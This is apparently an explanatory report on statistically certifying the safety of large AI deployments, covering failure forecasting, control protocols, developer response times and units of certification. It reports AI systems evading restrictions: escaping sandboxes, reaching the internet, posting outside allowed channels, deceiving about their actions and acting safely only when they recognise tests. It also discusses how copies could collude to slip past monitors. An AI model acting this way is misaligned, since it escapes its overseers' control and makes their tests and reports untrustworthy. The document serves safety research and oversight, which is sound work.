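The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describes the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer cannot tell in advance whether its forecast is one of these.

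In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would elicit the keyword with a probability above 50%. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions might not match its actions.

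Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of aggregate risk for up to 5,000 times as many queries as they had evaluated. To stay within that range for the 90 million tasks in the running example, a developer would need about 18,000 evaluation queries, which is feasible. But the forecasts are imprecise, and an aggregate risk that the method estimated at 0.1% could easily be 2%.

The forecast also assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They suggest repeating the calculation on live queries so the developer could see the risk rise before a failure occurred.

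### Estimating a rare answer to one query

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling is slow when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues speed this up with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity as it runs to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's.

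Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so the 100 add up to 0.01. Dividing by the 1,000 attempts gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model. Ordinary sampling would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to estimate a rate that low. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

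The method also showed how much the risk of a harmful answer can depend on a query's wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite each harmful query 25 times, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewrite. A developer that tested only the original wording could have certified the model as extremely safe. Estimates for many wordings are more useful, and the researchers used 30% of their rewritten queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70% fairly accurately.

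The approach therefore complements the forecasting method well, because it can supply elicitation probabilities for any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. But it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. The experiments covered only single questions to small models that don't reason before answering. The researchers could check their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to directly confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

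### Harms that require several steps

Some catastrophes would require an agent to complete several steps in order, such as obtaining money, renting servers and copying itself onto them. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what an evaluator can conclude if the agent fails all of these tests. The conclusion depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails.

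Suppose a harm takes four steps, and the agent succeeds at each with a small probability p. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp^4. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)^4/24. When B is large, the agent is much more likely to finish if it keeps its progress.

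Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four steps. If each failure erases all progress, these results imply, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has less than a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% bound holds for only ten attempts.

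The difference is enormous in the running example. If each of the 90 million tasks counts as one attempt at a step, and the budget is 0.1%, their formulas give these requirements at 95% confidence:

- If every failure erases all progress, the developer needs about 1,600 tests without a success, or 410 for each step.
- If the copies keep and share their progress, it needs about 690 million, which would take 10,000 copies nearly two years.

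The first figure is far smaller than 270 billion because small probabilities multiply. If the steps are equally hard, 1,600 clean tests support a success rate below about 0.18% for each step, and the probability of four such successes in a row is about 1.1 in 100 billion, which is the per-task target. But copies may well share progress, as agents did in the AISI incident, so a developer would need strong evidence before relying on the smaller figure.

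Multiplying also requires that an agent's chance of success at each step never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever happened in earlier steps. A cause shared by several steps can violate this requirement. Suppose that 1% of the time, something makes the agent succeed at every step, and otherwise it always fails. Each step then has a success rate of 1%, and multiplying four of them gives 1 in 100 million, but the true chance of completing all four is 1%. The calculation is also invalid if the agent can skip a step or find another route to the same harm.

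Finally, the prepared starting positions have to resemble those that an agent reaches in practice. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent begin a task and a second agent continue from the files it left. The second agent broke the safety rules in 11.5% of these relays. It broke them 17.8% of the time when tested from a clean start, but at almost exactly the relay rate when started from saved copies of the first agent's files. The clean start overstated the risk here, though on another task it could understate it.

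### When the developer changes the system

Most models would be obsolete long before they completed 3,000 deployments, or even 30. The developer therefore needs to know how far evidence about one version applies to the next.

The 2020 study of self-driving cars includes the example of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the table above, and is then updated by its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as for the original car. This last test is longer than the original because the manufacturer had 90% confidence that the first version met a strict goal, but has only 80% confidence that the second is no worse than the first.

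*AGENT-RISK* examines smaller changes, such as a stricter rule for blocking an agent's actions. The developer can replay the agent's old logs under the new rule. If every decision in an episode would have been the same, the log already shows the outcome. If the new rule would have stopped the agent, the developer can count the harm up to that point. But if it would have refused an action and let the agent try something else, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next, so the developer has to restore the saved state from that moment and run the agent again.

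Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried this on two rules for refusing risky actions, using 7,200 logged episodes of an agent working on a computer. For the second rule, they could conclude from the logs alone only that harm would occur in between 10% and 45% of episodes. Rerunning the unresolved episodes gave an estimate of 15.8%, and a live trial gave 16.5%. For the first rule, the estimate was 27.9% and the live result was 28.8%. The method led to the same decisions about both rules as live testing. Given that the logs already existed, it took about half as many agent actions as a live test designed to settle those decisions.

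The method is much less useful for a new model. When the researchers ran a different model on the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them, so the old logs couldn't replace any testing of that model. The method also assumes that nothing else about the system changes and that the agent doesn't react to news of the change. The main experiments concerned common harms, which occurred in about 3% to 29% of live episodes. Reusing old logs saves some testing, but it can't reveal failures too rare to appear in them.

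### Models that recognise a test

Every method above assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. If it can distinguish the two, a test record with no failures may show only how it behaves when its inputs look like a test.

An experiment in *AGENT-RISK* shows how a small cue can change an agent's behaviour. When the agent's instructions mentioned the blocking rule, it gave up on more tasks than the researchers had predicted from its earlier logs. The predictions held when they applied the same rule without announcing it. The agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but its reaction still made the earlier evidence misleading. Zhao, Xu and colleagues conclude that test results carry over only to situations whose cues also appeared in the tests, and they have no bound on the risk from agents that recognise oversight.

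More testing can't rule out a model that behaves safely only when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the deployed model is like this, and that each copy of such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over a window of real use. Such a model would pass every test that a safe one would pass, so even 270 billion test tasks without a failure should leave the 1% unchanged. If 10,000 copies of it were deployed, at least one would almost certainly fail, so the deployment's risk is about 1%, ten times the budget.

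The more efficient methods are just as vulnerable to a model that behaves differently in tests. A forecast from evaluation queries would extrapolate from the model's good behaviour in those tests, and an agent that deliberately failed at each step of a dangerous task would produce a clean record. Prior evidence about a permission system is less vulnerable, because the system works the same way whatever the model believes.

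A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work, including the ordinary clutter in an agent's files. The developer can also monitor real use, where there is no test to recognise. But a model might behave well until it had an unusually good opportunity to misbehave, and any serious failure the monitor missed would cause real harm.

### Which targets a developer can test now

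The table applies the rule of three to targets from earlier sections. The times are for 10,000 copies that each complete 100 tasks a day without a failure, and they assume that failures are independent and that the model doesn't recognise the tests.

| Where the target comes from | Failure probability per copy over 90 days | Clean tasks needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test, $1 million per failure | 1% | 2.7 million | 3 days |
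| Joint-failure harm, 1% common-cause share | 1 in 10,000 | 270 million | 9 months |
| Limit on the risk to the chemical works' neighbour | 1.25 in 100,000 | 2.2 billion | 6 years |
| Cost-benefit test, 1,000 deaths per failure | 1 in 1 million | 27 billion | 74 years |
| 0.1% budget divided among the copies | 1 in 10 million | 270 billion | 740 years |
| 5,000 deaths caused by one copy, slope of -2 | 1 in 100 billion | 2.7 quadrillion | 7.4 million years |

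A developer can test the first target before release and could test the second with enough computing power, though the second also depends on a reliable estimate of the common-cause share. Testing the third might be possible with a fast simulation of the equipment. Directly testing a general-purpose model against the last three is not feasible, because even a developer with 100 times as many copies would need most of a year for the fourth and more than seven years for the fifth.

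A strict budget is easier to test when few tasks could cause the harm. Suppose only 100 of the 90 million tasks in each window involve access to a power grid. The test must still cover the equivalent of 3,000 deployments, but these contain only 300,000 relevant tasks. If each task took ten minutes, a developer with a realistic simulation of the grid could run them all in five hours with the 10,000 copies. The developer would also have to show that copies doing the other 89,999,900 tasks cannot reach the grid, but engineers can check this by inspecting permissions and network connections, without waiting for a failure.

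## What a safety argument should certify: the copy, the model or the whole deployment

The unit of certification is the thing a safety case makes its claim about. It could be a copy, a subsystem (such as a copy and the software that monitors it), a model version, a deployment or a developer. A safety case can use evidence about permissions and network connections only if it covers more than the model.

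*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the usual definition of a safety case, which refers only to a "system". Most of these units could count as one. The table gives an example claim for each unit.

| Unit | Possible claim | Main evidence | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | This copy has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing in 90 days | Tests of single copies | Harm that requires several copies |
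| Subsystem | This copy has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of doing harm despite its monitors | Attacks by a red team on the copy and its monitors together | Causes that affect many subsystems at once |
| Model version | The model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, even without safeguards | Capability tests | Dangers from new tools, or from copies that work together |
| Deployment | The 10,000 copies together have at most a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in 90 days | All of the above, plus records of monitoring and response | Harm from the developer's other deployments and from other companies |
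| Developer | The company notices serious failures and stops its systems in time | Audits, drills and incident records | Flaws that nobody at the company has noticed |

A single copy is the easiest unit to test but an odd one to certify. It has the same weights as every other copy and differs only in its instructions, tools, permissions and current task. Tests of a copy that drafts documents are a poor guide to how a copy that manages servers will behave.

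A big advantage of making a claim about a model version is that the number of copies may hardly matter. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of current systems could argue that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If that is true, 10,000 copies working separately can't cause one either, although copies that pool their work might. But this argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that systems able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities in question. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position has to argue that the model won't use its abilities or that safeguards will stop it, and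 many of those safeguards are outside the model.

Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. GPT-6 Astra was then less than a month old, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. At that pace, a 90-day window could include several versions.

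### Six steps for a whole deployment

Clymer and colleagues certify the whole deployment, but they begin with smaller pieces. Applied to the running example, their method has six steps:

1. Describe the deployment and its setting: 10,000 copies, their monitors and the staff who supervise them, for 90 days.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy sending the model's weights outside the company.
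3. Justify any assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves. For example, outside experts could try to steal the weights to test the company's security.
4. Divide the deployment into subsystems, such as one copy with its monitors.
5. Estimate the chance that any subsystem causes one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Estimate the chance that subsystems cause one by interacting.

The result is a tree of claims, in which smaller claims or direct evidence support each larger one. The developer can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If it split its 0.1% budget equally between steps 5 and 6, each copy's target in step 5 would tighten from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million.

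The last step is the hardest. Clymer and colleagues concede that most of their safety arguments are impractical for large collections of AI systems. An evaluator can train one copy to attack a mock company and measure how much it achieves, but training a thousand to do so together would be much harder. Clymer and colleagues suggest identifying the harms that a group could cause more easily than a single copy, then estimating whether the copies could cooperate well enough to cause them and whether they would. A developer could measure how much better groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies perform, and how many forbidden messages they could exchange before a monitor noticed. These methods are still proposals, so a claim about the whole deployment has the weakest support on collective failures, even though covering those failures is one of the main reasons to make the claim.

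### Why the developer's reaction matters

For step 5, Clymer and colleagues replace the formula 1 - (1 - p)^n with a calculation that accounts for the developer's reaction to a failed attempt, such as a copy trying to send the weights to an outside server. For simplicity, they assume an extreme policy in which the developer shuts down every copy as soon as it catches one clear and competent attempt at a catastrophe, and restarts only when evaluators have approved the safety case again. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. An attempt can also fail unnoticed, and another may then follow.

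Under this policy, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. The second happens only if the first went unnoticed and failed, so it adds (1 - s - c)s, and so on. The whole series adds up to s/(s + c), which gives:

risk = (chance of at least one serious attempt) × s/(s + c)

If 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches the other 99%, the last term is 1%. If the developer catches only 49%, it doubles to 2%, because half of all attempts fail unnoticed and leave the copies free to try again. (The formula slightly overstates the risk when there are too few attempts for the series to run its course.)

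Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a serious attempt over the 90 days, and 1% of attempts succeed while the developer catches the rest. Each copy then has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the harm, which equals the target found by dividing the risk budget among the copies.

| Copies | Chance of at least one attempt | Risk if nobody reacts | Risk if everything stops at the first catch |
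|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

With 10,000 copies, stopping after a failed first attempt makes almost no difference, because there is rarely a second attempt to prevent. The formula that Clymer and colleagues call naive is therefore nearly right. With a million copies, stopping reduces the risk from 9.5% to 1%. Adding more copies no longer increases the risk, because at least one attempt is already almost certain and the risk depends only on whether the first one succeeds.

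However, 1% is ten times the budget. To stay within 0.1% for any number of copies, the developer would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 attempts. That is demanding, but it is much easier to test than a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, because a red team can make the attempts itself instead of waiting for a copy to misbehave. If the monitors caught 3,000 attempts in a row, the developer could use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the monitors miss at most 1 in 1,000.

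The 3,000 attempts would need to vary, since repeating one strategy reveals little about the others. The red team would also need to be at least as resourceful as the copies. Clymer and colleagues add that successive attempts aren't independent, because a copy whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn something about the controls. They suggest giving the AI systems in the test a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

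A policy of stopping everything would also be hard to maintain. With a million copies, the first attempt would come after nine days on average, so the deployment would almost never complete its 90 days, and the developer would want to restart it. If the developer restarted after every catch without fixing anything, all ten attempts expected in 90 days would go ahead, and the risk would return to 9.5%. Stopping therefore reduces the risk only if the deployment stays stopped or the developer removes the cause.

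### When copies act faster than the developer

The formula assumes that attempts come one at a time, with enough time to react after each. If one misleading message prompts many copies to act within minutes, the developer may catch the first attempt and still be too late to prevent the others. With a 1% chance of success for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

- 1% for one attempt
- 9.6% for ten simultaneous attempts
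- 63% for 100 simultaneous attempts

If the message affects 1% of the copies, a deployment of 10,000 makes 100 attempts and a deployment of a million makes 10,000. The number of copies therefore matters again. (The risk would grow more slowly if the copies all used the same method, since it might fail for all of them.)

OpenAI has published its response times for a breach in September 2026, when a model in training used a fault in a network setting to reach the internet. The company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In 18 minutes, the 10,000 copies in the running example would complete 12,500 tasks, and a million copies would complete 1.25 million.

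OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, 2026). Ten thousand copies would complete about 400 tasks in that time. Most of the delay would probably come before the instruction, while people noticed the problem and decided what to do. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If its teams could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. In that full hour, 10,000 copies would complete about 42,000 tasks.

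An hour can be fast enough to prevent some harms. OpenAI replayed the records of July's attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. A replay is weaker evidence than a new attack because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. An hour would be much too slow for a copy that could erase a hospital's records and backups with one command.

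A safety case that relies on the developer's reaction should therefore include a maximum response time and an estimate of how much damage the copies could do in that time. The estimate has to increase with the number of copies.

### Whether developers do stop

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. In one case the model posted to public pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions allowed it to communicate only through Slack, a workplace messaging service. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the company as saying that it paused the deployment "due to incidents like these". OpenAI resumed the deployment on a limited scale after fixing the weaknesses the model had exploited.

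This is good evidence against the assumption that nobody reacts, but OpenAI seems to have stopped only after several incidents. In the example where 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches the rest, stopping at the first catch limits the risk to 1%, and waiting for a third raises that limit to about 3%.

OpenAI stopped work twice more that summer and autumn. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. After the network breach on 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. This second halt was closer to the policy that Clymer and colleagues imagine, because a single incident prompted it.

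All three pauses come from one company, and they affected research or internal use. Pausing a service that customers rely on would be harder. Clymer and colleagues note that if hospitals or power grids came to depend on AI systems, suddenly losing those systems could itself do significant damage. A developer might then hesitate to pause a system even though its safety case assumed that it would.

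Competition is another reason to hesitate. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. A company has an obvious interest in restricting its rivals, but the disadvantage is probably real, and a safety case shouldn't assume that a developer will keep accepting it voluntarily.

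The developer also has to decide what counts as an attempt. thezvi would have liked OpenAI's new training guidelines to treat an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This fits the formula well, because the formula's whole benefit comes from reacting to failed attempts. A company that takes each blocked attempt as proof that its monitors work, and changes nothing, faces the higher risks in the table's third column.

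But no company could stop for every blocked action. Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 700 agent decisions a day, so stopping for each one would mean a shutdown about every two minutes. The developer therefore needs to define what counts as a serious attempt before deployment begins, when it is under less pressure to explain away an inconvenient one.

### Allowing single failures

Because tests miss rare inputs, Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that every copy in a large population will always behave safely. They instead propose making the system fault tolerant, so that no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, car designers accept that a brake cable will occasionally snap, but they can fit independent brakes to each wheel so that the driver can still stop.

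Suppose a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting something harmful over the 90 days, and two monitors check its actions. Each monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. If all these failures are independent, the chance that harm gets through is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

This meets the target set by dividing the risk budget, although no part of the subsystem is nearly that reliable. A developer can also test each part. The tests would require 3,000 copies to each complete a window without a failure, and each monitor to catch 300 harmful actions without a miss.

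The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the copy and its two monitors fail independently. Suppose that 1% of the copy's failures come from a cause that also disables both monitors, such as a message that misleads all three. The chance of harm then rises to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the target. Making the monitors more reliable under ordinary conditions would barely reduce that chance. Monitoring also costs money, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors.

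A developer that relies on fault tolerance can therefore accept isolated failures, but it must show that failures seldom have a shared cause. The beta-factor model covered causes shared between copies, but a copy and its monitors can also fail from a shared cause. Clymer and colleagues would list the possible shared causes and argue that each is unlikely. For example, the copy and its monitors might have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or they might deliberately wait for a chance to misbehave together.

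They rate this kind of argument as only moderately strong, because it's hard to know whether the list is complete. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which also rely on listing risks.

Expanding a deployment gradually helps with isolated failures. If these failures become more frequent as the developer adds copies or assigns longer tasks, the developer will probably notice before they are common enough to coincide. Failures with a shared cause may come without this warning. Clymer and colleagues give the example of AI systems that pretend to be safe until they can act together.

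### What developers certify in 2026

OpenAI's guidelines apply to the training run, a unit the table doesn't include. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

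Besides the model itself, the guidelines cover how the developer trains it, the sandbox that contains it and the monitors that watch it. They also include claims about the developer's own procedures. The journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research manager then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically.

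But the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. A developer could follow all of them and still have no limit on the risk from 10,000 copies that serve customers. The guidelines are still relevant to large numbers of copies, since July's attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents.

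The usual unit for deployment is the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that meet the definitions in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. It covers those that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, models that it uses internally, where the danger is that they get around oversight. The laws define which models are covered, but the company is responsible for complying. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that one OpenAI subsidiary is responsible for the European rules and another for the Californian ones.

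A deployment is distinct from both the model and the company, and this matters for the rules on reopening a safety assessment. According to Blockport, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs an update. Growth from 10,000 copies to a million could raise the risk per window from 0.1% to almost 10% without changing the capabilities or the integrations. A six-monthly review might account for the growth, but by then the larger deployment could have run for two full windows.

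The guidelines on training have a similar gap. They require a plan for pausing all related runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. An increase in the number of copies is not a new problem in this sense, even if the safety case depended on the smaller number.

Future laws may not close the gap. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities and promises continued support for state legislation in the meantime. A rule based only on capabilities, like a capability threshold, would not depend on the number of copies.

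In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. One reason, according to IT之家, is that the risk increases once a model enters internal use, because employees can then give it wider access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and other internal systems. The weights may be the same before and after, which is a strong argument against certifying the model alone.

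Outside assessors have also begun to examine claims about several units at once. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
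- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first two claims are about the model, and the third is about the record of every copy in internal use. More copies make the third claim harder to satisfy, since one attempt by any copy would make it false. The fourth depends on the monitors as well as the model. thezvi welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

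A developer could easily add the missing number to its safety case. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a decision to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window. A certificate could similarly cover up to 10,000 copies with a specified set of tools for 90 days, and lapse if the developer exceeded any of these limits.

### The case for smaller units

The best reason to certify something smaller than a deployment is that evaluators can test it many times. They can run a copy and its monitors through thousands of attacks in a week, but a whole deployment completes only about four windows a year. If something goes wrong, the fault is also easier to find in a small system.

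A certificate for a smaller unit can also be reused. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model. One safety case could cover what the model can do and how it responds to known attacks, and each hospital could add evidence about its own permissions, monitors and staff. Without the shared part, each hospital would have to run the same tests itself.

For harms that one copy can cause alone, certifying each copy and limiting the number of copies is enough to limit the total risk. Dividing the risk budget among the copies keeps the total within the budget however their failures are related.

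This reasoning fails if a copy behaves differently among other copies. The certified probability has to include failures that start with a message from another copy, as many did in July's attack, so evaluators can't measure it by testing one copy alone.

### The case for larger units

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues for a safety case that covers the whole system and its social setting. It cites a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a justification for using a system in a specific application and environment, which a general-purpose model doesn't have until someone puts it to use.

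They also argue that a model can't cause harm on its own. A model that knows how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone with hostile aims and the necessary resources can use it. This is less convincing for an agent that can act on the internet without a person's help, but even an agent needs a connection and some tools, which are part of the deployment.

One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor would worry about giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. An engineer can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, but only after learning from doctors that they are dangerous. The same safety case therefore has to include both the technical and clinical arguments.

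Certifying a unit larger than one copy also fits the risk budget, which covers harm from any copy or component. A safety case for one copy can't include the developer's response to failures, the number of copies or the causes of failure they share, because these are facts about the whole deployment.

A large safety case, however, is hard to check, because readers can more easily overlook a mistake in a longer document about more components. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, a danger highlighted by the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating.

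To remedy this, Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the deployment is dangerous, and that evaluators weigh it against the safety case, as in a trial. Auditors would keep checking the safety case during the deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence invalidated it. OpenAI's dissenting report is a step toward a risk case, but an employee who writes such a report may be reluctant to block a colleague's project.

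Smaller safety cases can serve as parts of a larger one. Clymer and colleagues build their case for a deployment from subsystems, and Habli and colleagues include a separate argument about the general-purpose model in their case for the whole system. This seems the best arrangement for a developer with a total risk budget, because evaluators can reuse the parts they can test well, while someone remains responsible for the total risk.

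### Evidence that would settle the choice

The disagreement is partly about how well tests of small units predict what happens in a large deployment, which a developer could measure. The developer could expand the deployment from 100 copies to 1,000 and then 10,000, and compare the failures at each stage with a prediction from tests of single subsystems. Minor failures would be common enough to count. If tests indicated that each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a minor failure per window, 10,000 copies should have about ten such failures. Twenty or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so that many would suggest the tests had missed something.

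If the predictions held at every stage, including those about how often failures clustered, there would be a good argument for relying on certificates for subsystems and limiting the number of copies. If failures per copy increased with the size of the deployment, a certificate would be valid only up to the largest size the developer had tried. Neither result would be conclusive about catastrophes, which may have different causes from minor failures.

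An outside team could test the developer's reaction with drills. It would stage harmless imitations of a serious attempt at random times, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long the developer took to stop the copies. By the rule of three, 300 successful drills in a row would support a claim that the response works at least 99% of the time. The drills should include copies that serve customers, because a developer that can halt its own research in 35 seconds might take much longer to cut off a hospital.
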